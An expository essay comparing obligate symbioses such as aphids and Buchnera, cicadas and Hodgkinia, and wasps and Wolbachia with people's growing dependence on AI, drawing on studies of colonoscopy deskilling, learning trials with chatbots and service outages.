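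In some cicadas, the bacterium *Hodgkinia* has split into several kinds of cell, each with only part of the original gene set. Two lineages in the same insect apparently share what they make, so a gene that breaks in one can survive in the other. If a different gene then breaks in the second lineage, the insect needs both. A National Geographic article reports that researchers found at least 17 circles of *Hodgkinia* DNA in a 13-year cicada, at least four of them in distinct cells, and that none had all the genes. One of the researchers guessed that the true number was between 20 and 50.

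These *Hodgkinia* lineages descend from a single bacterium that had all the necessary genes, so they came to depend on one another without any of them contributing anything new. The cicada gains no new nutrient from the arrangement but must pass on more lineages, because an egg that lacks one may lack an essential gene. Microbial Menagerie's *how a cicada endosymionts chromosome got split into many fragments* reports that cicadas with more complex *Hodgkinia* put more of its cells into each egg. Michalik and colleagues cite these cicadas as a possible example of a partnership that cannot escape its own decline.

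### The host's trap

The cicada's difficulty is a general one. Bennett and Moran call obligate, inherited symbiosis an evolutionary "rabbit hole" because the host comes to rely on a partner whose genome is deteriorating. A host can also come to need its partner for more than the benefit that started the partnership. Aphids without *Buchnera* produce few or no offspring even when their diet contains the nutrients *Buchnera* would supply. Because every aphid has long carried the bacterium, mutations that do harm only in its absence have been able to spread. Aphids now need *Buchnera* itself to develop, as well as the amino acids it makes. In principle, the same process can make a host dependent on a partner that never helped it.

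The bacterium's losses can also limit where its host lives. Some aphids feed inside galls, swellings on plants where the sap is probably richer. Their *Buchnera* has lost the genes for making certain nutrients, apparently because the sap supplied them. This loss may prevent the aphids' descendants from returning to poorer food.

Heat is another limit, because accumulated mutations have made many of *Buchnera*'s proteins unstable. The bacterium constantly makes large amounts of GroEL, a protein that helps others hold their shape, while *E. coli* makes comparable amounts only under extreme heat. In *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts*, Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues (2007) traced a large difference in heat tolerance between aphids to one missing letter of *Buchnera* DNA. The deletion shortens a run of 11 identical letters to 10 in the switch for a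 gene that protects proteins from heat, so the switch barely responds when temperatures rise.

To measure the effect, Dunbar and colleagues took two-day-old aphids from the same clone, some with the mutation in their *Buchnera* and some without, and kept them at 35 °C for four hours. An aphid that falls from its plant onto hot ground can reach this temperature. Most of the heated aphids with mutant bacteria never reproduced. By adulthood they had less than 0.1% of the *Buchnera* found in unheated aphids, while heated aphids whose bacteria lacked the mutation had about 30%.

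The experiment also found an advantage to the mutation, although its effect is often presented as a harm caused by genome decay. At a constant 15 °C or 20 °C, aphids with the mutation reproduced faster. The deletion appeared twice in laboratory colonies at 20 °C and took over completely or nearly so. It was also present in 13% of pea aphids collected in the wild, all of them from Wisconsin and New York; none of the aphids from Arizona or Utah had it. Selection probably favours it in cool places. A one-letter deletion in such a run may also be fairly easy to reverse, unlike the loss of a whole gene. The case is good evidence that an aphid's survival can depend on a detail of its partner's DNA, but weaker evidence that the partner is deteriorating.

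Mitochondria have lived in hosts for far longer than *Buchnera*, apparently without ruining them. Bennett and Moran suggest two reasons. Female animals can keep badly damaged mitochondria from reaching the next generation, which keeps harmful mutations from becoming fixed. The genes that control the copying of mitochondria are also now in the nucleus, where selection on the host maintains them. Bacteria that live in insects still have many of their own genes for controlling copying, and these genes can decay or develop selfish mutations.

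### Adding, replacing or doing without a partner

When a partner loses an ability its host needs, the host can sometimes acquire a second partner that has it. The aphid *Cinara cedri* contains a second bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, which makes amino acids that its *Buchnera* no longer can. *Buchnera* lost more abilities around the time *Serratia* arrived, so the aphid now needs both. *Serratia*'s genome has also begun to shrink. The review *Ecological Mercenaries* reports that in other aphids, several kinds of optional bacteria help their hosts survive short bursts of heat, possibly by helping *Buchnera* recover.

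Replacing a symbiont is more drastic. Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues examined 24 species of Japanese cicada in *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (2018). All had *Sulcia*, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus instead. The researchers compared the family trees of the cicadas and fungi and estimated that cicadas had lost *Hodgkinia* at least three times and probably more.

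The fungi are close relatives of *Ophiocordyceps*, a group that infects and feeds on cicadas, and their ancestors were evidently parasites. One can still grow in a laboratory dish, which suggests that it joined its host fairly recently. Its genome appears to contain the genes to make almost all the amino acids and vitamins, more than enough to replace *Hodgkinia*. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* found *Hodgkinia* in two of six cicada species and fungi in the other four. *Nutrient supplementation by genome-eroded Burkholderia symbionts of scale insects* concludes that the bacteria that help insects also often descend from pathogens.

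A few hosts seem to have stopped needing a partner altogether. Some leafhoppers switched from plant sap to the contents of plant cells, and may have lost their ancient bacteria as a result. For other hosts, dependence could end in extinction, although this is hard to observe. Bennett and Moran consider it possible, but note that most of these partnerships are millions of years old, so new host species must generally have arisen faster than old ones died out.

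*Hodgkinia*'s cicada hosts replaced it even though they could not do without the nutrients it made. Slonczewski asks what essential thing people would keep contributing if they became the mitochondria of their machines. Even a good answer would not secure their place, because something else might come to make the same contribution, as happened with *Hodgkinia*. Essential work does delay replacement, since Bennett and Moran describe replacements as rare compared with the rate at which new insect species form.

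If people are the hosts and AI systems the suppliers, people could switch systems much as they can switch crops, but they would still not be independent. The cicadas that replaced *Hodgkinia* still cannot live on sap alone, and Michalik and colleagues expect a new partner to begin the same decline as the old one.

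## Can a host come to need a partner that never helped it?

Some hosts may come to need a symbiont that never gave them anything they lacked. If every member of a species carries the symbiont for long enough, mutations that offset its harmful effects spread, and the host can lose functions that the symbiont happens to take over. The host then suffers when the symbiont disappears, although it is no better off than its ancestors were before the infection. This process is called evolutionary addiction. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, calls the result "addictive symbiosis", a term the biologist Angela Douglas had used in 2010.

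### Dependence and net benefit

A host can depend heavily on a symbiont that has left it slightly worse off, as some invented fitness values show. Suppose the uninfected ancestor had a fitness of 1.00, the infected host today has a fitness of 0.98, and the same host has a fitness of 0.60 after a researcher removes the symbiont. The host's dependence is the fitness it would lose now without the symbiont, 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38. Its net benefit is the change in fitness since before the relationship began, 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02.

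Natural selection can make a host need a partner that never helped it, even though every step is an improvement. A mutation that makes the infection less harmful spreads if its carriers do better than other infected hosts, even if it would harm an uninfected host.

### An infection that amoebae came to need

The clearest case developed in a laboratory, where a bacterial infection killed most of Kwang Jeon's cultures of the single-celled *Amoeba proteus*. A few amoebae survived with the bacteria living inside them, and within a few years their descendants could not live without the bacteria. Ahn and Jeon put bacteria from the dependent strain into amoebae that had never carried them (*Growth and electron microscopic studies on an experimentally established bacterial endosymbiosis*, 1979). The bacteria escaped digestion, and according to Sullivan the new hosts also became dependent.

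Jeon measured the percentage of amoeba clones (colonies descended from a single cell) that were viable. It was 93% before the infection and 82% among amoebae that had evolved with the bacteria, but it fell to 7% when the bacteria were removed from these amoebae. The amoebae had therefore come to depend heavily on the bacteria without regaining their ancestors' viability.

In *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, Lorch and Jeon (1980) removed the bacteria by growing the amoebae at 26.5 °C. The heat alone could have harmed the amoebae, but injecting fresh bacteria rescued them if done early enough, which suggests that they were dying for lack of bacteria. After a longer period without bacteria, the damage became irreversible. Nuclei from the deprived amoebae still worked when transplanted into normal cells, so the damage was probably elsewhere in the cell.

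The dependence may come partly from an enzyme that makes S-adenosylmethionine, a compound cells use in many reactions. The infection suppresses the amoeba's own production of the enzyme, and the amoeba relies on the bacteria instead. If this causes the dependence, the amoeba's production evidently doesn't recover in time once the bacteria are gone.

### A wasp that cannot make eggs alone

*Asobara tabida* is a small wasp whose larvae grow inside fruit fly larvae. It carries *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives in the cells of many insects and passes from mother to offspring. *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* (Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues, 2001) reports that every wasp tested from 13 populations was infected. Females cleared of the bacteria with an antibiotic produced no mature eggs, though they otherwise seemed normal in size, weight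 and behaviour. Cured males were fertile. The same antibiotic did not stop egg production in *Asobara citri*, a close relative without *Wolbachia*, so the drug itself was an unlikely cause.

Each *A. tabida* wasp carries three strains of *Wolbachia*. To find out which one the females need, Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues gave wasps antibiotic doses too low to clear all the bacteria, then bred lines that had lost different strains (*Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, 2004). Every female without the strain wAtab3 was sterile. Twelve generations later, when the drug could no longer have an effect, females in all four surviving lines produced about 250 eggs each, including those with wAtab3 alone. Once cleared of all *Wolbachia*, females from these lines produced no eggs.

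The other two strains show how such bacteria can spread without helping their hosts. When a male carrying one of them mates with a female that lacks it, about 78% of the daughters die. Females that carry the strain avoid this loss, so they leave more daughters. Dedeine and colleagues suggest that wAtab3 may have spread along with these strains, or may once have had the same effect.

Pannebakker and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the wasp's dependence evolved through programmed cell death, a normal part of egg production in insects. According to the review *Wolbachia and the insect immune system*, the wasp responded to infection by killing cells, and *Wolbachia* suppressed that response. Because the wasp needs some cell death to make eggs properly, it evolved a stronger cell-death signal to overcome the suppression. When an antibiotic removes the bacteria, the stronger signal is no longer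 suppressed and destroys the developing eggs.

In *The evolution of obligate mutualism*, Aanen and Hoekstra (2007) saw this proposal as a possible route from parasite to essential partner, in which the host comes to need the parasite because it has compensated for the parasite's harm. How much the host needs the parasite varies even within the species. According to *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, females cured of *Wolbachia* make no eggs if they come from a French population, while those from a Canadian population make a few that abort.

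*Wolbachia* may also have made a wasp gene for egg production redundant, and the gene then decayed. In fruit flies, *Wolbachia* can restore egg production in females with a defective copy of one such gene, so the bacterium can at least mask this kind of damage. Alternatively, wAtab3 may leave a toxin in every egg and supply the antidote only to daughters that inherit the bacterium. A similar mechanism may exist in the single-celled *Bodo saltans*. *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont* reports that it depends on a bacterium with several apparent toxin and antidote systems. If the wasp's own genes have changed, its dependence is probably permanent, but if it is only being poisoned, it could escape by evolving resistance to the toxin.

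### How exploitation can lead to a merger

Law and Dieckmann (1998), in *Symbiosis through exploitation and the merger of lineages in evolution*, showed mathematically that two species can merge even if the partnership only harms one of them. In their model, each species can live alone or with the other. When they live together, a "victim" loses resources to an "exploiter" and gets nothing in return. Each species evolves two traits: the rate at which an individual loses resources to its partner, and a trait that affects how often the pair produce offspring that are already together. At first such joint offspring are very rare.

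If defence doesn't reduce the victim's fitness, the victim evolves to block the flow completely. Until then, selection favours joint offspring in the exploiter and separate offspring in the victim, so the species don't merge. Once the flow has stopped, selection favours neither joint nor separate offspring.

The result can change if defence makes the victim worse at living alone. Law and Dieckmann set the victim's death rate outside the partnership at D × exp(ω(s − s₀)²), where D is the original death rate, s is the victim's rate of loss to the partner, and s₀ is the initial value of s. The constant ω, which they set at 10, controls how steeply the death rate rises as s moves away from s₀. Reducing s by 0.1 from s₀ raises the death rate by about 11%, and reducing it by 0.3 makes the death rate about two and a half times as high.

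Better defences still help the victim inside the partnership, so they keep evolving until victims that live alone die faster than they reproduce. Joint offspring are then better for the victim as well as for the exploiter, and the two species come to reproduce as a single unit. The victim comes to need the partnership even though its population ends at a little over half its original size, and it could barely maintain a population alone. The exploiter's population is larger than before, and it could still live alone as well as it did originally.

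Dependence can be one-sided in real partnerships too. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, paired the single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* with algae that live inside it. In some pairings each partner could live without the other, in others both needed the partnership, and in others only one did.

The merger in the model requires the victim's defences to burden it even when it is alone. Law and Dieckmann think a victim could easily have defences that switch on only when a partner is present, which would remove this burden. They took the idea of the burden from Jeon's amoebae, so the amoebae are consistent with the model but don't independently confirm it.

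### Why removal experiments cannot measure benefit

Measuring net benefit requires knowing the ancestor's fitness. Jeon could measure it because the infection began in his laboratory, but nobody can measure it for a partnership that is millions of years old.

| Case and measure | Before the partner | With the partner now | After removal | Dependence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented host (fitness) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
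| Jeon's amoebae (viable clones) | 93% | 82% | 7% | 75 points | −11 points |
| Victim in Law and Dieckmann's model (population) | 4,500 | 2,531 | 212 | 2,319 | −1,969 |
| *Asobara tabida* (eggs per female) | Unknown | About 250 | 0 | About 250 | Unknown |

A removal experiment measures only the middle two values, 0.98 and 0.60. If the invented ancestor had a fitness of 0.68 instead of 1.00, the partner would have brought a net benefit of 0.30, but removing it would still reduce fitness from 0.98 to 0.60. Treating that drop as the partner's benefit overstates the benefit whenever the host has lost some of its ability to live alone.

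Researchers sometimes infer benefit from dependence. Removing all the *Wolbachia* from the fruit fly *Drosophila paulistorum* kills it, and *Infectious Speciation Revisited* reports that researchers have suggested on this basis that the bacteria serve vital functions that benefit the flies. But the deaths show only that the flies now need the bacteria.

Sullivan proposes an indirect test. If a host needs its symbiont for something that its distant relatives do unaided, its ancestors could probably do it unaided too. The leafhopper *Euscelis plebejus* produces embryos without abdominal segments when an antibiotic removes its bacteria, and removing only some of the bacteria causes a partial loss of segments. Since insects had segments long before leafhoppers had these bacteria, Sullivan concludes that the embryos must have adapted to the bacteria's presence.

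The test can show that a symbiont created the host's need for it, but not whether the host gains or loses overall. Bacteria in many leafhoppers also make nutrients missing from plant sap, so an insect could be addicted to its bacteria and still gain from them. The same uncertainty applies to the wasp *Asobara tabida*. Its ancestors could surely make eggs without *Wolbachia*, but Dedeine and colleagues allow that the strain wAtab3 may at first have increased the number of eggs, as another strain does in a different wasp.

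Sullivan has interpreted one result both ways. When researchers remove *Wolbachia* from filarial nematodes, a group of parasitic worms, many of the worms' cells die. *Anti-filarial Activity of Antibiotic Therapy Is Due to Extensive Apoptosis*, a 2011 paper Sullivan co-wrote, described the bacterium as clearly benefiting its host by preventing these deaths. Sullivan's 2017 article treats the same finding as a sign of addiction, because the worms' ancestors must have controlled cell death without the bacterium.

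### Partners that do help

Sullivan ends by suggesting that addiction "may be the rule rather than the exception" in biology and in society. A few well-studied cases cannot support so broad a claim, and many symbionts clearly supply something useful. Bedbugs, for example, live on blood, which contains too little vitamin B, and their *Wolbachia* has genes for making it that the bedbugs lack. Newton and Rice (2020), in *The Jekyll and Hyde Symbiont*, compared all the sequenced *Wolbachia* genomes and argue that the bacterium may also supply nutrients to other hosts. But mutual benefit is hard to prove, and Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, find little direct evidence for it in many endosymbioses that appear to benefit both sides. In their models, the relationship usually shifts towards the symbiont exploiting the host, especially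 when each host cell contains many symbionts.

Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) made the broadest comparison of dependence across species in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*. They collected experiments on 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts, including insects, plants, fungi and worms. For each partnership, they calculated the percentage of the host's fitness that was lost when the symbiont was removed. The invented host would score 39%, because it loses 0.38 of its original fitness of 0.98.

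Removing symbionts that pass from parent to offspring reduced host fitness by an average of 52%, compared with 21% for those that hosts pick up from their surroundings or from unrelated hosts. Fitness fell by 43% when the symbionts removed were ones that provide nutrients, and by 28% when they were ones that protect against enemies. Hosts depended most on inherited symbionts that provide nutrients, losing 61% of their fitness without them. The partnership's age made no significant difference among the 54 partnerships for which Fisher and colleagues had dates.

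The pattern has exceptions. Giant tubeworms on the sea floor cannot live without bacteria that each generation acquires afresh, while aphids inherit a protective bacterium called *Regiella* and can lose it without appreciable harm. Part of the gap between nutritional and defensive symbionts may come from how the experiments were done, since a defensive symbiont seems useless unless researchers expose the host to a realistic number of enemies. The results are correlations, so they don't establish that inheritance causes dependence.

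Inheritance of a symbiont could increase the host's dependence in two ways. A symbiont that needs its host's offspring to survive may become more helpful, and a host lineage that always has the same symbiont has more opportunity to become addicted to it. Fisher and colleagues cannot distinguish between these because their measure does not compare hosts with their ancestors. They also included only bacteria with a reported benefit and left out those known for manipulating their hosts' reproduction, as many *Wolbachia* strains do. Their study therefore cannot show how common addiction is.

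### Bottled water

Sullivan's comparison with society begins with drinking fountains. As bottled water became popular, builders installed fewer fountains and owners neglected the old ones. The 2015 edition of a plumbing code halved the number that buildings must have. A university in Florida built a football stadium with none, which saved on construction and brought in money from water sales. Spectators there depend on bottled water, although earlier crowds drank for free.

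Sullivan grants that bottled water has some advantages over fountains, and that such examples don't apply directly to biology. Companies promoted bottled water deliberately, whereas no organism plans an evolutionary addiction. The spectator's body also hasn't changed, and the university could install fountains next year. Sullivan's other example, the marketing of baby formula in poor countries, involves the body more directly, because a mother who stops breastfeeding soon makes less milk. But the next mother can still breastfeed, while every *Asobara tabida* female without wAtab3 is sterile.

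The stadium example also shows how people can become dependent without losing any ability, because their surroundings have adapted instead. If a bank closed its branches because most customers used its AI assistant, a customer who preferred the branch would need the assistant too. An experiment that took the assistant away would leave her without a way to bank, which would make the assistant look very valuable. To find out whether the assistant had made her better off, a researcher would have to compare her with customers from before it existed. Researchers could use bank records to make that comparison, which biologists cannot make for the wasp.

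## Are people losing the ability to work without AI?

Researchers can test people before they start using an AI system, while they use it, and when they have to work without it again. Jeon tested his amoebae at the same three stages, and AI is recent enough for the method to work on people. The studies closest to this design are of doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

### Doctors with and without help

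During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics now use AI systems that mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, most of it without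 AI.

On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. The doctors did better with the system than without it, but apparently no better than before they had it, like the hypothetical host that needs a symbiont that never helped it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could distort the randomised trials that have made these systems look useful. The trials compare examinations with and without AI, often by doctors who already use it. If using AI has made their unaided work worse, the comparison exaggerates what AI adds, just as removing a symbiont can exaggerate how much it benefits its host.

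The Polish result has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list, and the centres did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. Centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had partly been luck. Much of the fall also came from the five women doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a fall that chance could explain. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a change in the mix of patients could have played a part.

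In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after giving it up. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

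| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again | Dependence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 2.9 points | −3.1 points |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −0.5 points | −1.6 points |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 3.2 points | 7.6 points |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors clearly improved with AI, but almost none of the gain seemed to remain afterwards once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors. Before that adjustment, the group appeared to have kept over half the gain, but the three doctors who had found polyps least often before AI did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed.

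Pedersen and colleagues found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting improvement, but their study was too small to exclude a moderate loss. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent Polish figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the two ranges overlap. The studies also counted different things. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, much of what AI adds is the detection of very small adenomas. If doctors who use AI become less watchful for these, a study that counts only larger polyps would miss the change.

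*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors for three years at a single centre that put AI in half its examination rooms. It compared 4,712 patients, matched between the two groups. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas before the centre introduced AI got better at it. Of the three studies, one found a loss, and it covered the shortest period. That finding is a reason to keep checking, but it does not prove that doctors are losing the skill.

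### Learning with AI, then working alone

The Polish doctors already had a skill they could lose. Most other experiments test people who are still learning, so a low score without AI shows that they learned less, but they may not have lost any skill they already had.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the largest of these trials, held at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test afterwards,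 according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the test as students who had practised without AI, so the safeguards prevented the harm but did not help students learn more.

Adults learning a skill for work can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 experienced programmers do two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask a chatbot that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Programmers who had the chatbot averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors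 and fixed them by themselves, which is probably how they learned. The chatbot did not save a significant amount of time.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 people. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant was removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first trial, people who had used it solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. But that trial excluded anyone who did badly in the practice phase, and weak participants could get through that phase with the assistant's help. The second trial instead screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the third trial, on reading comprehension,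 the scores were 76% with prior AI use and 89% without. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in all three trials, though in the second the difference could have been due to chance.

Some students learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays without help after a week.

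Participants' goals may explain much of the disagreement between the trials. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible and paid everyone the same. Liu and colleagues also paid a flat rate, with no penalty for wrong answers. AI seems to help people who are trying to learn, but when people are just trying to finish a task, it seems to spare them the effort that would have taught them something. If so, the trials that found harm are more relevant to ordinary work, where most people use AI to get something done.

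Results within each trial also varied with how people used AI. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the chatbot write everything averaged 39%. In Liu's second trial, people who asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and people who asked for hints solved 76%. Contractor and Reyes likewise found that gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among the few who had it write for them. But participants chose how to use the AI, so some of these differences may have existed already. Those in Liu's trial who had access to AI but ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access, which suggests that the keener participants chose to work without it.

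*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured people's performance on logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could ask an AI for help at a low or high cost. Between the first phase and the last, the average score rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 when the cost of help was high and by 1.32 when it was low. The pattern fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the statistical evidence is weak, and even the heaviest users of AI improved.

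### When the service stops

Unexpected outages, as well as planned experiments, can show how people work without AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied outages of software that suggested replies to customer-support agents. During these outages, agents who had used the software for some time still resolved chats faster than they had before they had it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

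At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop handling Italians' data through ChatGPT, and the company blocked the service there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so some programmers probably recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT.

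The size of that fall is doubtful. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. ChatGPT had also been public for only four months by then, so few people could have lost skills by relying on it.

Later interruptions affected far more users. ChatGPT worked badly or not at all for much of 10 June 2025, and a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, interrupted it again on 18 November 2025. Outages like these are weak evidence of lost skill, because most end within hours and many people can put a task off until the service returns. Output may fall that day only because people expect the service to come back.

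### Four levels of dependence

A person who cannot do a job without AI may have lost the skill through disuse or never learned it. An organisation may depend on AI because it no longer has the staff or procedures to work without it, even if many people elsewhere could do the job. An economy has no fallback when so many organisations depend on AI in this way that none can take over another's work.

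The evidence on whether people lose skills they already have comes mostly from the colonoscopy studies, and it is mixed. Good randomised trials have tested whether AI keeps people from learning skills in the first place, but they last between a few minutes and a few weeks, while learning a profession takes years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews these trials and describes one with 117 participants, in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned. Such a short trial cannot show whether someone who works with AI for five years ends up less skilled than someone who does not.

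Employers could also stop training people. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on software development, calls this the "skill pipeline problem". If AI reduces demand for junior programmers and gives those hired fewer chances to learn, fewer people will become the senior programmers companies still need to check code. The paper cites a fall of nearly 20% in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 since late 2022. AI is only one possible cause, since technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practise in a style that suggests AI assistance, while established users had not changed their habits. It does not claim that AI caused the difference.

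Senior people may also be better able to learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which patent lawyers drafted with an AI assistant and then worked without it. The senior lawyers improved, but the junior ones did not. Such results matter more as AI tools take over larger pieces of work. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers would learn even less from coding agents, which can carry out a task with little guidance, because the programmers would not have to work out what to ask.

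None of these studies measures whether an organisation could go back to working without AI. The Polish centres still had their doctors, and the Norwegian doctors could give up AI because colonoscopy without it remained normal practice. Researchers would have to take AI away from an organisation that had already reorganised around it, which few managers would allow. Outages come closest to such a test, but an organisation that copes for an afternoon might not cope for a year. A firm without a fallback would also have less power to bargain with its AI supplier.

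There is almost no evidence on whether whole economies are losing the ability to work without AI. Italy blocked one product for a month, but people could use other tools or still reach the blocked one. The Cloudflare failure is perhaps more instructive because it interrupted many services at once. Having several AI suppliers offers less protection if they all rely on the same company.

### Can people get an ability back?

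A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas can practise, whereas *Buchnera* cannot recover a lost gene. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The doctor can also learn from colleagues, books and recordings, and her children won't inherit the loss. However, none of the studies here retrained people afterwards, so nobody has measured how long recovery from AI use takes.

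Lost skills are harder to restore when a cohort goes untrained, because each generation learns from the one before. If trainees in one decade don't learn to work without AI, the next decade's trainees have fewer people to learn from, and a skill could eventually disappear from a profession even though people are as able to learn it as before. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the US nuclear weapons programme had lost the knowledge needed to make a material for its warheads. The programme had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. It eventually made the material again, after delays and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. A lost institutional skill is therefore easier to recover than a lost gene, but an organisation may discover the loss only when it needs the skill.

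People can also see such a loss coming and try to prevent it. A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, though they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. In 2013, the US aviation regulator had urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Natural selection cannot preserve a gene in case the partner that made it redundant might one day disappear.

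People have come to depend on older technologies without becoming helpless. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who fears that writing will make people forgetful. Few people now memorise long poems, and no modern state could run without written records, but every child still has to learn to read. If schools stopped teaching reading, literacy would collapse within a couple of generations, though people would still be capable of learning it.

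Cooking may have changed human bodies as well. Humans have smaller teeth and guts than expected for an ape of their size, and the anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that these are adaptations to cooked food. In a German survey of people on raw-food diets, about 30% of the women under 45 had irregular or absent periods. If Wrangham is right, this is an inherited dependence like the wasp's, and retraining cannot undo it. The dependence does little harm because almost anyone can light a fire. But the most capable AI systems run in data centres owned by a few companies, and a person who relies on one can lose access to it overnight.

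## What stops partners of different species from cheating each other?

Two species that need each other completely, such as Licklider's fig tree and wasp, can still exploit each other. Delivering pollen can take a wasp time and energy, and she can lay her eggs in a fig without doing it. A wasp that doesn't pollinate should therefore leave more daughters than one that does. If the daughters inherited this behavior, pollinating wasps would become rarer every generation until the trees had no seeds.

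When partners use their own resources to help each other, one may take help without giving any. Biologists call such a partner a cheat, although a wasp or a bacterium has no intention to deceive. Yet figs and their wasps have been partners for about 80 million years, and plants have traded with root fungi for over 400 million, so something must usually make helping benefit the helper.

### Help that returns by itself

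Sometimes a helper gains because its partner is in better condition. Bacteria that supply a plant with nitrogen help it grow more leaves, the leaves make more sugar, and some of the extra sugar reaches the bacteria. This is called partner-fidelity feedback, and it doesn't require the plant to distinguish good bacteria from bad.

Suppose that helping reduces the helper's fitness by c and increases the partner's by b. If a share f of the partner's gain returns to the helper, the helper benefits overall when fb > c. For example, if c is 2 and b is 6, the helper benefits only if more than a third of the partner's gain returns to it.

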